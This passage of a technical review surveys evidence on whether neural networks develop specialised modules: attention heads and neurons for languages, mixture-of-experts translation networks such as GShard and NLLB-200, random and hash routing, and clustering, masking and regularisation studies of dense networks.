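Which heads researchers find depends on the contrast they use. Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2-7B and classed four of the top five heads that Zhang and colleagues had identified as language heads. This makes sense because replacing the name of the target language mainly removes information about language. But the head that Zhang and colleagues had called critical had almost no effect in the new test.

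Work on smaller units has found similar switches. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) identifies directions in the hidden state, and amplifying them makes a model translate where it had failed to switch languages. Neurons active mainly for one language are a less reliable guide. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that two methods for finding these neurons selected largely different sets, and that zeroing the neurons raised perplexity without a matching fall in task performance.

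*CRANE* (2026) got a clearer result by selecting neurons for their causal effect instead of their activity. Switching off the neurons selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, with much smaller effects on other languages. The test measured comprehension rather than translation, but the result is another reason not to infer an expert's function from the tokens it receives.

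It is less clear whether any of these parts specialise in translation itself. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that language models convert a sentence into a representation of meaning shared across languages, then generate the target language from it, using the same mechanisms as for text in one language. In Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed contribution per source language and one per target language explained 93% of the variation in BLEU between language pairs, so mechanisms specific to a pair could explain little of it.

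Brinton and colleagues also found by intervention that the heads with the most influence on correct translations strongly affect whether the model writes grammatically in a single language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads they studied with random ones only on translation, so their results don't conflict with this. A head could be necessary for preserving meaning in translation and serve the same function when the model summarises or answers a question.

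## Later translation networks with experts: languages, domains and random routing

A network that translates many languages can give each language its own experts, which a network trained on a single language pair cannot do. Shazeer and colleagues trained a network on twelve language pairs, but its experts were not examined. Researchers later built much larger multilingual networks and looked more closely at their experts.

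Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, moved expert layers into the transformer. In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block follows the attention heads and processes every token separately. The researchers replaced every second feed-forward block with a mixture-of-experts layer and trained networks of up to 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English. The largest took 22 processor core-years to train. Their best dense network, which had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years and translated less well.

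Their router assigned tokens partly at random. It sent each token to the expert with the highest weight, and also to the runner-up with a probability of twice the runner-up's weight. With weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the runner-up would process the token 54% of the time. Each expert also had a fixed capacity, and a token skipped the layer if both its experts were full.

### Experts for particular languages

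NLLB-200, Meta's translation network for 202 languages, has 12 expert layers with 128 experts each. These 1,536 experts contain 51.6 billion of the network's 54.5 billion parameters. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022) asked whether someone who needs only a few languages could discard most of the experts. Load balancing kept all the experts in use across the whole training mixture, but it didn't prevent each language from using mainly a few of them.

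They scored each expert by

importance = (share of tokens for which it is the router's first choice) × exp(its average weight on those tokens)

An expert that comes first for 4% of tokens with an average weight of 0.5 scores 0.066, while one that comes first for 5% with an average weight of 0.2 scores only 0.061. Koishekenov and colleagues computed the scores for all languages together, for each language pair, and for each language (encoder experts by source language, decoder experts by target language). They then kept the highest-scoring experts in each layer and removed the rest without retraining. The remaining experts took over the tokens of the removed ones, which makes this a fair form of ablation.

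The table shows the results of keeping 288 experts, or 19%, in tests on 53 languages. The measure is chrF++, which compares sequences of characters and words in the output with those in a human translation. "High" and "very low" refer to how much training data a language has.

| Network | All directions | High to high | High to very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,536 experts | 36.81 | 45.41 | 31.89 |
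| 288 experts, chosen per language | 36.61 | 45.35 | 31.82 |
| 288 experts, chosen per language pair | 36.59 | 45.37 | 31.79 |
| 288 experts, same for all languages | 35.34 | 43.20 | 31.68 |
| Dense network, 3.3 billion parameters | 35.81 | 44.18 | 31.45 |

Removing four-fifths of the experts lowered the score by only 0.2 points when the experts were chosen separately for each language, but by 1.5 points when the same ones were removed for every language. Across all 202 languages, choosing per language lowered the score by about 0.3 points. A variant of BLEU showed a slightly larger drop, probably because the pruned network occasionally added repetitions or paraphrases after a correct translation.

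The gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points is the main evidence that some experts specialise in particular languages, and it comes almost entirely from languages with more training data. For translation into the very-low-resource languages, the common set of experts did about as well as a tailored one, so these languages may have few experts specific to them. Many experts also seem unnecessary for any language, since Koishekenov and colleagues could remove the same half of the experts for all languages without loss.

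They also used the Jaccard index to measure how much the most important quarter of experts overlapped between language pairs. Two quarters chosen at random would have an index of about 0.14.

- In the encoder, different source languages had indices of 0.33 to 0.48. The target language made no difference, because the network receives the code for it only in the decoder.
- In the decoder, pairs with the same target language had indices of 0.55 to 0.87, and pairs with different targets had 0.13 to 0.39. The highest of these were for French and Asturian, which are both Romance languages.

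The decoder experts for two unrelated target languages could overlap no more than they would by chance. When Koishekenov and colleagues grouped languages by the importance of their decoder experts, Russian appeared next to Belarusian, and Portuguese next to Asturian and French.

An earlier analysis of ST-MoE, an encoder–decoder network, found no specialisation by language. According to Koishekenov and colleagues, ST-MoE's designers attributed this to their routing and load balancing. NLLB-200 has language-specific experts even though it was also trained with load balancing, so load balancing alone doesn't prevent them.

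It is less clear whether these experts do anything specific to a language as a whole. Different languages mostly use different words, and related languages share many, so a router that sorted tokens by word could produce much of the same pattern. The pruning results are better evidence than the overlaps because they measure an effect on translation, but they compare tailored sets of experts with a common set. A direct test of functional specialisation would keep only the decoder experts chosen for French and check whether translation into Korean suffers more than translation into French. The study also covers only one network, the only public translation network with experts at the time.

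### Experts for particular subjects

Text within a single language pair can differ by subject and style. In *Investigating the potential of Sparse Mixtures-of-Experts for multi-domain neural machine translation*, Chirkova, Nikoulina and colleagues (2024) trained networks on several such "domains", including European law, medical documents, patents, film subtitles and TED talks, along with general text from the web. Each expert layer had ten experts and sent each token to two of them. The researchers hoped that related domains would share experts and conflicting domains would use different ones.

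To compare domains, Chirkova and colleagues recorded how often each expert was the router's first choice on each test set. Subtitles and TED talks, both spoken language, activated similar experts. Patents and medical patents were also similar to each other in the experts they activated, although the medical patents came from a collection that was not used in training. Routing was therefore specialised by domain, but only to a degree. The researchers concluded that domains are themselves fuzzy, and that routing in their most robust network depended more on the tokens than on the domain label.

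The experts brought no advantage over a dense network of similar size. The table gives average BLEU scores for German to English on the domains seen in training. "Wider" means the feed-forward blocks have more intermediate values.

| Network | Parameters | Operations | BLEU without domain labels | BLEU with domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 56 million | 0.44 billion | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Dense, 1.5 times wider | 69 million | 0.57 billion | 40.6 | 41.1 |
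| Dense, 5 times wider | 160 million | 1.44 billion | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| With experts | 170 million | 0.57 billion | 41.7 | 42.1 |

The experts scored about one point higher than the dense network with the same number of operations, but only matched the wide dense network, which had about the same number of parameters as they did. This suggests that the gain came from the extra parameters rather than from how the experts divided the domains. The wide dense network was also faster than the experts on the two newer types of graphics processor tested, despite doing 2.5 times as much arithmetic, because those processors handle large matrix multiplications efficiently.

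Chirkova and colleagues also tried to sharpen the division between domains. In the table, the domain label is an extra token at the start of the sentence. Giving each domain its own router made the choice of experts depend more on the label, but the BLEU score was 42.0, compared with 42.1 for a single router. Separate routers also made wrong labels more harmful. When subtitles were labelled as patents, their score fell from 30.5 to 24.7 with a single router and from 30.1 to 17.6 with separate ones. Adapters, which are small added blocks dedicated to single domains, did worse overall, at 41.0. Imposing a division by domain therefore seems to gain little, which fits Drexler's expectation that the best boundaries between subjects would be soft.

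### Choosing experts at random

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts*, found that a network with experts can still translate well when it sends tokens to random experts. This is evidence against the idea that such networks translate well because their experts specialise. The paper's main comparison is with the Switch Transformer, a 2021 design whose learned router sends each input to one expert.

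Zuo and colleagues first examined learned routers in networks with two experts, trained to translate German and Vietnamese into English. One router sent nearly everything to the same expert. In the Switch networks, the chosen expert had an average weight of only 0.55 to 0.60, and they concluded that the router was in effect choosing at random. The weights alone don't show this, because a router could divide the languages perfectly, sending every German sentence to one expert and every Vietnamese sentence to the other, with a weight of 0.55 each time.

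Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the learned router with random assignment left translation quality about the same. They also trained a Switch network to translate from Czech to English, then removed its router and picked one of the two experts at random. The BLEU score fell only from 20.6 to 20.4. With two experts, a random choice sends about half the inputs to the expert that the router would not have chosen, so the experts must have been nearly interchangeable, and the learned router had produced almost no functional specialisation in this network.

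Zuo and colleagues then designed a method, THOR, that deliberately makes experts interchangeable. For each batch of sentences, training proceeds as follows:

1. In every expert layer, it picks two experts at random.
2. It runs the whole batch through the first expert of each pair, which gives one set of probabilities p₁ for the next token, and again through the second expert of each pair, which gives another set p₂.
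3. It computes the usual translation error for both runs and adds a penalty for disagreement, multiplied by a number α that the designer sets.

The penalty is

½ [KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

where KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first is correct. One run gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other 0.6 and 0.4. The translation errors are −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, or 0.73 together. The divergences between the two predictions, one in each direction, are about 0.092 and 0.105, and the penalty is their average, 0.098. With α at 5, the value used for the smaller data sets, the penalty adds 0.49 to the error. Training therefore strongly pushes different experts towards the same predictions, which is nearly the opposite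 of a division of labour.

The trained network also picks its experts at random. On Czech to English, it had a BLEU score of 22.4 whether it chose one expert per sentence or one per token. The table compares other BLEU scores. Each network with experts had two per layer in the first two tests and four in the rest.

| Test | Dense | Learned router | Random experts with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
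| German to English, small data set | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 |
| Vietnamese to English, small data set | 29.4 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| English to German, large data set | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.4 |
| English to French, large data set | 43.2 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| Average of 20 directions, ten languages and English | – | 22.4 | 24.4 |

In the last test, random experts matched a network with a learned router, 32 experts and 18 times as many parameters.

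Most of the improvement comes from the agreement penalty. On Czech to English, removing it lowered the score from 22.4 to 20.8, about the same as the learned router's 20.6. So without the penalty, random routing was no worse than learned routing. Zuo and colleagues did not train a learned router with the same penalty, so the comparison can't show whether random routing is itself an advantage.

The small number of experts is a more serious limitation, because two or four experts leave little room for specialists in innovation or leading roles. In a further test on English to German, networks with learned routers improved as the number of experts grew from 2 to 16 to 64, and overtook a dense network with the same amount of computation. Networks with random experts trained to agree also improved. The test did not include a network of 64 random experts trained without a penalty, so it remains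 unclear whether learned routing begins to matter at that size.

### A fixed expert for every word

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* describes a different control, in which Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) assigned each vocabulary entry to a fixed expert before training. The expert still received the token's hidden state, which contained information about context, but context did not affect which expert was chosen. To balance the load, the main version went through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent token and assigned each to the expert with the least work so far.

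They tested this on predicting text, mostly online discussions, not on translation. The table gives perplexities on the discussions, where the dense network scored 24.96.

| Experts | Learned router | Fixed assignment |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 23.73 | 23.23 |
| One layer of 128 | 23.58 | 22.95 |
| Five layers of 16 | 22.93 | 23.27 |

The fixed assignment performed better than the learned router with many experts in a single layer, and slightly worse with several layers of fewer experts. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more with few experts, because a wide range of assignments can work when there are many.

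Roller and colleagues also tested other ways of assigning words to experts in models with one layer of 64 experts. Random assignment without balancing scored 23.27 (lower is better), almost as well as the balanced assignment. Putting similar words in the same expert was worse, at 23.99, while spreading them across different experts gave 23.22. These results are consistent with a possibility the researchers had considered, that similar words might need fine distinctions and so benefit from separate experts. They count against the intuitive idea that an expert should handle a coherent group of words, such as words about speed.

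Choosing the expert by a token's position in the text gave 25.14, slightly worse than the dense network, so in these networks it mattered that an expert kept receiving the same words. The fixed rule makes routing perfectly specialised by word, and each expert may well learn how to process the words it receives. Its results show that the division doesn't have to be learned during training, not that a division is useless.

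### What the controls refute

Together, these experiments show that a network can translate well without learning specialists. In the translation networks of Zuo and colleagues, choosing experts at random worked as well as learned routing, and better once training made the experts agree. In text prediction, assigning words to experts arbitrarily often worked better than learning the assignment.

The results also weaken Drexler's inference that incentives to specialise and delegate grow as tasks become wider. Translating in 20 directions is a wider task than translating in one, but making the experts more alike improved translation by 2 BLEU points. The test used only four experts, so it is far from decisive.

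The controls do not rule out specialists under learned routing, because a network may divide its work even if it could have done equally well without dividing it. In NLLB-200, some experts mattered more for some languages than for others, and which experts to keep depended on the language. In the small-scale Czech–English network, however, the two experts remained interchangeable even though the router learned alongside them. Whether specialists form probably depends on the number of experts and on how varied the material is, but these studies differ in too many other ways to separate the two effects.

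### Exclusive and shared experts in a language model

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) switched off one language's experts and measured the effect on other languages. This is closer to the test missing for NLLB-200, though the model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general language model with 48 expert layers. They gave it the same reading-comprehension questions in ten languages and counted how often the router selected each expert.

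For each language, they took the 15 experts that the language used most in each layer. They divided how often a language used an expert by the sum of that expert's frequencies over all ten languages. An expert is "language-exclusive" if one language accounts for more than 40% of this sum, and "shared" if none does. Suppose the router selects an expert for 30% of Swahili tokens and 4% of the tokens in each of the nine other languages. Swahili's share of the sum is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.36), or about 45%, so the expert counts as exclusive to Swahili even though more than half of its use comes from other languages.

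Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle layers. Routing was also most similar across languages in the middle layers. The paper is inconsistent about which languages have the most exclusive experts. The main text lists English and Chinese, but an appendix lists the low-resource languages, Swahili and Bengali.

Chen and colleagues then prevented the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, so that other experts took their place. They measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems and how consistently it answered in the language of the question. The table gives both as percentages, with accuracy first.

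| Experts switched off | Swahili | Bengali | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 90.8 | 84.8 / 97.6 | 88.8 / 86.0 | 86.4 / 88.0 |
| Early layers | 6.8 / 95.6 | 53.6 / 99.2 | 85.6 / 86.8 | 87.2 / 89.6 |
| Middle layers | 48.0 / 88.8 | 84.0 / 98.0 | 90.0 / 86.0 | 86.4 / 88.4 |
| Late layers | 20.4 / 85.6 | 72.4 / 24.8 | 90.4 / 12.4 | 88.0 / 3.6 |

With its late French experts switched off, the model solved the problems as well as before but almost never answered consistently in French. Switching off its early Swahili experts left it answering in Swahili but getting nearly everything wrong. Switching off other languages' experts usually had little effect. These results are much better evidence of functional specialisation than any routing table, and they come close to a double dissociation between understanding a language and writing in it. In a translation test, switching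 off the late experts also cut the share of output in the right language, from 90.8% to 13.1% for French and from 95.7% to 21.3% for German.

However, the exclusive experts for one language also affected another. Switching off the early Bengali experts lowered accuracy in Swahili by 20 points, and switching off the early Swahili experts lowered accuracy in Bengali by 12. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so these experts may help with languages that are rare in the training data. The middle layers have few exclusive experts, so this intervention switched off fewer experts there. The lack of effect in those layers is therefore weaker causal evidence that they work independently of language than Chen and colleagues claim.

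Finally, they tried to improve weaker languages by steering the router towards experts used for English or Chinese. In layers 10 to 39 (counting from 0), they raised the router's score g for each chosen expert to

g + λ × W × |g|

where W is the steering language's share of the expert's use and λ sets the strength. With g at 2, W at 0.6 and λ at 0.5, the score would rise to 2.6. They identified the chosen experts from English and Chinese alone, as those for which neither language's share exceeded 70%, so "shared" has a different meaning here than in the ten-language analysis.

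Steering towards English raised average accuracy on another set of mathematics problems from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards Chinese raised it to 81.5%. Steering towards English helped in Swahili, French, Spanish and Bengali but not in Japanese or German. Chen and colleagues see a link to how closely the languages are related, but most of the differences are tiny. Each language's score is a multiple of 0.8, as it would be with 125 questions per language, so a gain of 0.8 points is one question. They also report the results for the best value of λ. Only the gain for Swahili, from 52.8% to 60.0%, is large enough to be interesting, and it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total improvement from English steering. Steering in the early or late layers reduced performance.

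## How far ordinary trained networks separate into modules

Designers set the boundaries of experts, attention heads and the two halves of AlexNet before training. The strong form of Drexler's claim is that training itself tends to produce modular systems. If so, modules should also form in dense networks that nobody divided in advance. Researchers have mainly looked for them by searching the connections between neurons for clusters and by working out which connections a particular subtask needs.

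### Clusters of connections

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network's weights as a graph. Each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. A module is then a group of neurons with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest of the network. For a division into k groups, the measure is

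n-cut = W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + Wₖ/Vₖ

where Wᵢ is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and Vᵢ adds up the strengths of all the links of each neuron in the group. Suppose the links within a group have a total strength of 10 and the links to the outside a total of 5. Each internal link counts twice in V, once for each end, so V is 25 and the group contributes 5/25, or 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of link strength that leaves a group, so lower values mean a more modular network. Nobody can try every possible division, so the researchers used spectral clustering, an algorithm that places strongly linked neurons close together in an abstract space and then groups neighbours.

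The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images, then pruned them by gradually removing 90% of the weights as training continued. A network with few strong weights can fall into clusters by chance, so as a baseline they made 320 copies of each network and shuffled the weights within each layer of the copies. A network with a lower n-cut than all 320 copies is more modular than about 99.7% of comparable random ones. They trained some networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training to reduce overfitting. The table shows the average n-cuts for four groups, converted into percentages.

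| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 copies | Link strength leaving a group | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

The effect is smaller than the figure of 99.7% suggests. The shuffled copies differ very little from one another, so a difference of a few percentage points can make a trained network more modular than all of them. Even in the most modular set of networks, 43% of the link strength runs between groups. Before training the figure is about 60%, but more than half of the drop also occurs in the shuffled copies, so that part comes from having fewer weights and not from their arrangement. The paper calls the trained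 networks "still rather monolithic".

The clusters also do not have to correspond to subtasks. The researchers also trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which contain no subtasks to discover. All ten networks that memorised the labels were more modular than their shuffled copies, and about as modular as the networks trained on clothing without dropout. Networks that failed to learn random labels were mostly no more modular than their shuffled copies. This kind of modularity therefore seems to accompany learning even when the data has no structure.

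*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), the successor to this paper, found a less consistent effect. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks, which slide filters over an image, more modular than their shuffled copies. But large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether networks form clusters when a task has separable parts, using images of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining them. Networks trained on the second version were more modular relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms, so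 the result only weakly supports the idea.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* tested whether clusters matter to a network's performance by switching them off one at a time and comparing each with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were disproportionately likely to be among the groups whose loss did the most damage, but losing a cluster did not always do more damage on average than losing a random group. The neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same features of the images, though not to the same classes.

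### Which weights a subtask needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that a cluster of connections may not have a function of its own. They began with a function and searched for the weights it needs:

1. They trained a network on the whole task and then froze its weights.
2. They gave every weight a switch, which was on with a trainable probability that started at 0.9.
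3. They trained only the switches, using examples of one subtask and a penalty that turned off any weight the subtask did not need.
4. They kept the weights whose switches ended with a probability above one half. This selection is called a mask.

Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights that the subtask needs, so researchers can test two subtasks for a double dissociation.

Csordás and colleagues trained one set of networks to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and a signal specified which one to perform. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition, a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, tended to add the numbers even when the signal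 specified multiplication. In LSTM networks the two operations were more entangled, and keeping only the addition weights tended to produce invalid answers. The researchers concluded that networks have some tendency to use different weights for different functions.

The other set had to perform the same function twice, adding a to b and c to d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The most efficient solution would be to learn addition once and use it for both pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the feedforward networks. Guessing would score 1%.

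| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but between two learned copies of the same function, addition. LSTM networks separated the copies even more cleanly. Comparing the two experiments, Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. A double dissociation alone therefore can't show that a network divides its work by kind of processing, because the parts may do the same thing for different inputs.

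To reuse one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to bring both pairs to the same place and send their sums to different outputs. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is hard to learn because the same weights have to move the data and do the calculation. A transformer avoids part of this difficulty because it applies the same weights to every token. But transformers also failed to reuse functions fully when carrying out written commands. They developed weights specific to certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the others.

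Each arithmetic network learned two tasks. The study also covers image classification, which is closer to a single task, and found weights used for only one class of images. Removing them significantly lowered accuracy on that class.

Masks can also mislead, because a search through thousands of weights may assemble a subnetwork for addition that training never produced. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* mentions a finding that even networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. The inverted masks are more convincing, because there is no particular reason for the rest of the network to depend on an accidental subnetwork.

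### Regrouping the neurons of language networks

In the feed-forward block of a transformer, each neuron computes an activation from a token's hidden state, multiplies a fixed vector by that activation, and adds the result to the block's output. Many networks first set negative activations to zero, so those neurons add nothing. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of these neurons in T5-Large, a dense language network with 700 million parameters. They asked whether neurons that activate together could serve as experts.

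In one study, researchers multiplied the activations of each pair of neurons and added up the products over the training examples. They then divided the neurons into groups of 32, putting pairs with high totals in the same group where possible. A small router learned to predict which groups would be most active on a given input, and the network computed only those. The networks kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters.

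The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large on three tests when it used only 20% of its neurons. "Ideal" selection means computing every activation before choosing the most active groups. This saves no computation, but it shows how well a perfect router could do.

| Groups | Selection | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Neurons active together | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
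| Neurons active together | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |

With ideal selection, random groups of neurons do almost as well as groups of neurons that are active together. The experiment therefore mainly shows that each input needs only a small share of the neurons. The better evidence for natural groups is that they are easier for the router to select, which adds one to four points.

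The router also used the groups very unequally. In a smaller version of T5, it selected some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%, whereas equal use would have been 20% each. Zhang and colleagues interpret the frequently selected groups as general experts and the rarely selected ones as experts for particular inputs. Dense networks have no load balancing, so designers who make experts share work equally may be imposing a pattern that training would not have produced. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) showed that developers can also continue training a dense model in this regrouped form without adding parameters.

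Some of the same researchers then examined what the groups do. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answer to 576 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 529 were about which of two senses a word had, 39 were about whether a fact of a certain type was correct, and eight came from classification tasks such as judging sentiment. For each question, they picked the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted the answer. They called a group a functional expert if it contained more of these neurons than chance would explain.

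They regrouped T5's neurons into 16 experts per layer and compared it with a Switch Transformer that had 16 real experts per layer. The table gives the percentage of groups that were functional experts.

| Network | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Random | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| T5 | Regrouped after training | 34 | 21 | 12 |
| Switch Transformer | Random | 23 | 5 | 0.3 |
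| Switch Transformer | Its own experts | 35 | 26 | 22 |

The neurons for facts and tasks are much more concentrated in the experts than in random groups. The difference is smaller for word senses. T5, the dense network, comes fairly close to the Switch Transformer, which has real experts. This suggests that some of the specialisation in expert layers would appear without a router. However, the comparison favours T5 because its groups were fitted to the trained network, whereas the Switch Transformer's experts had fixed boundaries from the start.

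Zhang and colleagues also divided each layer of T5 into 96 groups of neurons and added random noise to the groups that best predicted the answers on four classification tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the network no better than guessing. Once the disturbed share exceeded 6%, disturbing groups did more harm than disturbing an equal number of individually chosen neurons, so the neurons in a group appear to work together.

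But the noise also harmed performance on five classification tasks that were not used to choose the groups, which shows that these groups are important for classification in general. The experiment did not test whether T5 could still tell correct facts from false ones, so it does not show a dissociation between functions.

The effect was much smaller in the Switch Transformer. Zhang and colleagues restricted which experts the router could use in the last four layers, then trained the network further on each task. The average score was 74.5 with only functional experts, 72.8 with an equal number of other experts and 73.2 without restriction. The further training may have allowed the other experts to take over.

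The groups formed early in training. The ranking of experts by how well they predicted each answer was largely stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of single neurons didn't stabilize until about 75%. An average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron, but the rankings of random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than those of the experts, so averaging can't fully explain the difference.

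### Causes in networks that learn several functions

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) gave a small network a problem that was easy to divide. It had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input, so the network in effect had to learn four unrelated tasks. After ordinary training, the network mixed the inputs in its hidden layers and separated them again before the output, although it could have processed each input in its own channel. There are far more ways to mix and then separate the inputs than to keep them apart throughout.

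Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the activations during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α for an activation h. When α was 0, every neuron received equally strong noise, and the network still mixed its inputs. When α was 1 or 2, more active neurons received stronger noise, and four separate channels emerged.

Their analysis of a network with one hidden layer helps to explain the difference. The noise increases the squared error, on average, by

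σ² × (sum of w²|h|^α over all hidden neurons and their outgoing weights w)

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose two neurons carry the signals a and b to two outputs, each through a weight of 1. The squared weights add up to 2. The neurons could instead carry the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the outputs could recover a and b through four weights of 1/√2 or −1/√2. Those squares also add up to 2. With α at 0, the noise therefore costs the same either way, and training has no reason to keep the signals apart.

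In this example, the same is true with α at 2, because the total is a² + b² in both cases. Consistent with this, Qian and colleagues trained a linear network, whose neurons only compute weighted sums, and it stayed mixed even with α at 2. In their main network, neurons responded ten times as strongly to positive inputs as to negative ones. With neurons like these, mixing and unmixing signals is no longer neutral, and separate channels can give a lower total.

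Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, and the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs. Dropout is also noise that grows with activity, since setting a large activation to zero changes more than zeroing a small one. This might explain why dropout made the pruned image networks more modular, which the researchers found surprising and could not account for.

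Penalising connections can have a similar effect. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They added a penalty proportional to the sum of |w|^γ over the weights w. With γ at 1, the penalty pulls all weights towards zero equally strongly, so it removes many small ones. With γ at 2, the pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so most weights become small but not zero.

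Shi and colleagues measured how much each weight affected each calculation, and gave a layer a higher score if its important weights affected fewer calculations. A strong penalty with γ = 1 raised the median score in the deepest hidden layer from 0.28 to 0.88, while the first layer remained largely shared. A penalty with γ = 2 produced much less specialisation. Keeping only the weights that mattered most for one calculation preserved that calculation and impaired the others.

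They could also connect the extracted parts differently to compute a(a + b) without retraining. This is closer to modularity than the duplicated adders of Csordás and colleagues. But each calculation had its own outputs, which encourages separation.

A related penalty is larger for long connections than for short ones. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) arranged the neurons of a recurrent network on a grid and trained it on 20 cognitive tasks. When they applied this penalty and let neurons swap places, neurons with similar functions ended up next to one another. A plain sparsity penalty did not have this effect, which is unsurprising because a neuron's position makes no difference unless the penalty depends on distance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where functional groups lie than about why they form. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

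### Causes in networks that learn one task

These networks all learned several functions that the experimenters had defined in advance, so they are weaker evidence about networks trained on a single task such as translation. Two other studies are closer to that case.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train each network on one game on a small grid, such as reaching a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The networks were rewarded only for success. The researchers added a wiring penalty, periodically swapped neurons and removed the weakest weights. The networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, and a third module in a three-dimensional version of the game. The researchers confirmed the modules' functions by changing their weights.

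In the obstacle games, the modules became completely independent under a strong wiring cost, though the success rate fell moderately. In another game, where the network had to choose between two keys, both modules kept using the information about which key was right, so the wiring cost left in place a connection that the task required. But Soligo and colleagues gave the networks the positions of objects as separate coordinates and used separate outputs for moves along each axis, whereas the grammar and meaning of a sentence are not separated in the input.

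In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained networks on a single task, classifying photographs. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into 4, 8 or 16 modules and, for each image, kept only the module with the strongest overall activation. Two terms added to the error rewarded a clear choice of module for each image and equal use of the modules across a batch. This design resembles an expert layer with load balancing, except that the modules' own activations replace the router.

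Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Modules were chosen without using the photographs' labels, yet classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, went to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict. This is evidence of routing specialisation on one task, but it was produced by competition that the experimenters had added. Penalising connections between modules lowered accuracy and did not give the modules recognisable roles, so separating the connections is not enough to make modules take on different functions.

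Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same two incentives but kept all the modules on during training. The modules still came to prefer different categories, but they relied on one another and, unlike modules that had worked alone during training, did not work well when used one at a time.

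## What experts in large language models respond to, and what training conditions change

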